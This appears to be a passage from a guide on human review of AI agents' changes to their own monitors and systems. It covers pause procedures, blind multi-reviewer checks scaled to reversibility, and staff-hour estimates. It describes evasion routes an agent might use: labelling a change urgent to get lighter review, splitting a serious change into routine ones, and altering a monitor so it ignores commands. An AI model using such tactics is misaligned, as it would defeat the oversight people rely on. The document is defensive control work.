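1. Any reviewer can pause the agent or the change alone, without asking a colleague or the agent's developers. The company decides in advance what a safe pause looks like, since stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could itself do harm.
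2. The reviewer calls an incident lead, who is on duty at all hours and works for neither the review team nor the product team. The call goes through a phone or paging system that the agent can neither read nor use.
3. The reviewer reports what they saw, when and where the evidence is. "The new monitor ignored these four commands" is more useful than "I'm going to reject this".
4. The incident lead tells everyone who may be holding related evidence. Blinding ends at that moment for the changes involved. Reviewers who have not yet recorded a verdict do so first only if it takes no more than a minute.
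5. After the emergency, someone who has heard nothing about it reviews the change from the raw evidence, and the company leaves the earlier verdicts out of its independence statistics.

The company should not punish people for false alarms raised in good faith. It should also rehearse the route for raising alarms, perhaps by planting a fault and dividing its signs among three reviewers.

Emergencies create pressure to approve changes quickly as well as to stop them. If the monitor crashes at night, waiting for two blind reviews could leave the agents unwatched. In that case, one reviewer could approve a repair that expires after 24 hours unless it passes a full review. Only the incident lead should be able to declare an emergency. Otherwise, an agent could get a lighter review by describing its change as urgent.

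### Which checks for which changes

The company can sustain these measures if it matches them to the damage each change could do. The table below divides the 1,000 monthly changes into three classes, again with invented numbers.

| | Routine | Serious | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rewording an error message | Changing what the monitor reports | Deleting the only copy of old logs |
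| Reviewers | One, drawn at random; a second for a random fifth of changes | Two, blind, with different evidence | Three, blind, including one from outside the company |
| Discussion | None | After the first verdicts, if they disagree | Always, after the first verdicts |
| Time per reviewer | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Changes per month | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Staff hours per month | 540 | 216 | 150 |

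The estimate for the serious class assumes that reviewers disagree on a fifth of the changes and that each dispute takes two hours of staff time. The estimate for the irreversible class includes an hour's meeting for all three reviewers. The total is 906 hours, less than the 1,050 needed to give every change two half-hour reviews with arbitration. Planting faults in 5% of the work would add about 45 hours of review. These figures leave out the case manager's time and the time needed to write the faults.

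For every class of change, reviewers read the raw evidence before the agent's account, and any one of them can block the change. This reading order takes almost no extra effort once the software enforces it. The same is true of random assignment, removing reviewers' names and clearing the agent's memory. For routine changes, these measures and the random second review are enough, because the company can undo a mistake.

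The change to the monitor is at least serious. The engineer would read the code and run the existing tests, while the specialist would read the logs and compare the alerts from the old and new versions. The second review is worth the hour it takes because the two reviewers examine different evidence. One reviewer could be permanent and the other chosen at random from people with the necessary skills. The manager would no longer count as a technical approver. The manager could still refuse the change after both reviewers had approved it, but could never overrule an objection.

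The company should run the old and new monitors side by side for a month and compare their alerts, because it can restore the old monitor in minutes but can't recover alerts that the new one never sent. This takes some computing power but little staff time, and it gives the company another chance to find a flaw that both reviewers missed.

Mistakes in irreversible changes cannot be corrected later, which justifies the outside reviewer, the longer reviews, several days' delay and rewriting reviewers' comments to disguise their style. Waiting is usually safe, since the old logs will still be there next week. Where waiting could itself cause permanent damage, the company should decide in advance which emergency actions staff may take.

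The agent must not choose the class of its own changes. Staff should write the rules, and if nobody can confidently classify a change, it should go into the higher class. An agent could still split one serious change into ten routine ones. The comparison used to reveal slow drift, between the current system and the system at the start of the year, would also expose this if someone ran it on the whole system every month and reviewed the accumulated difference as a single serious change.
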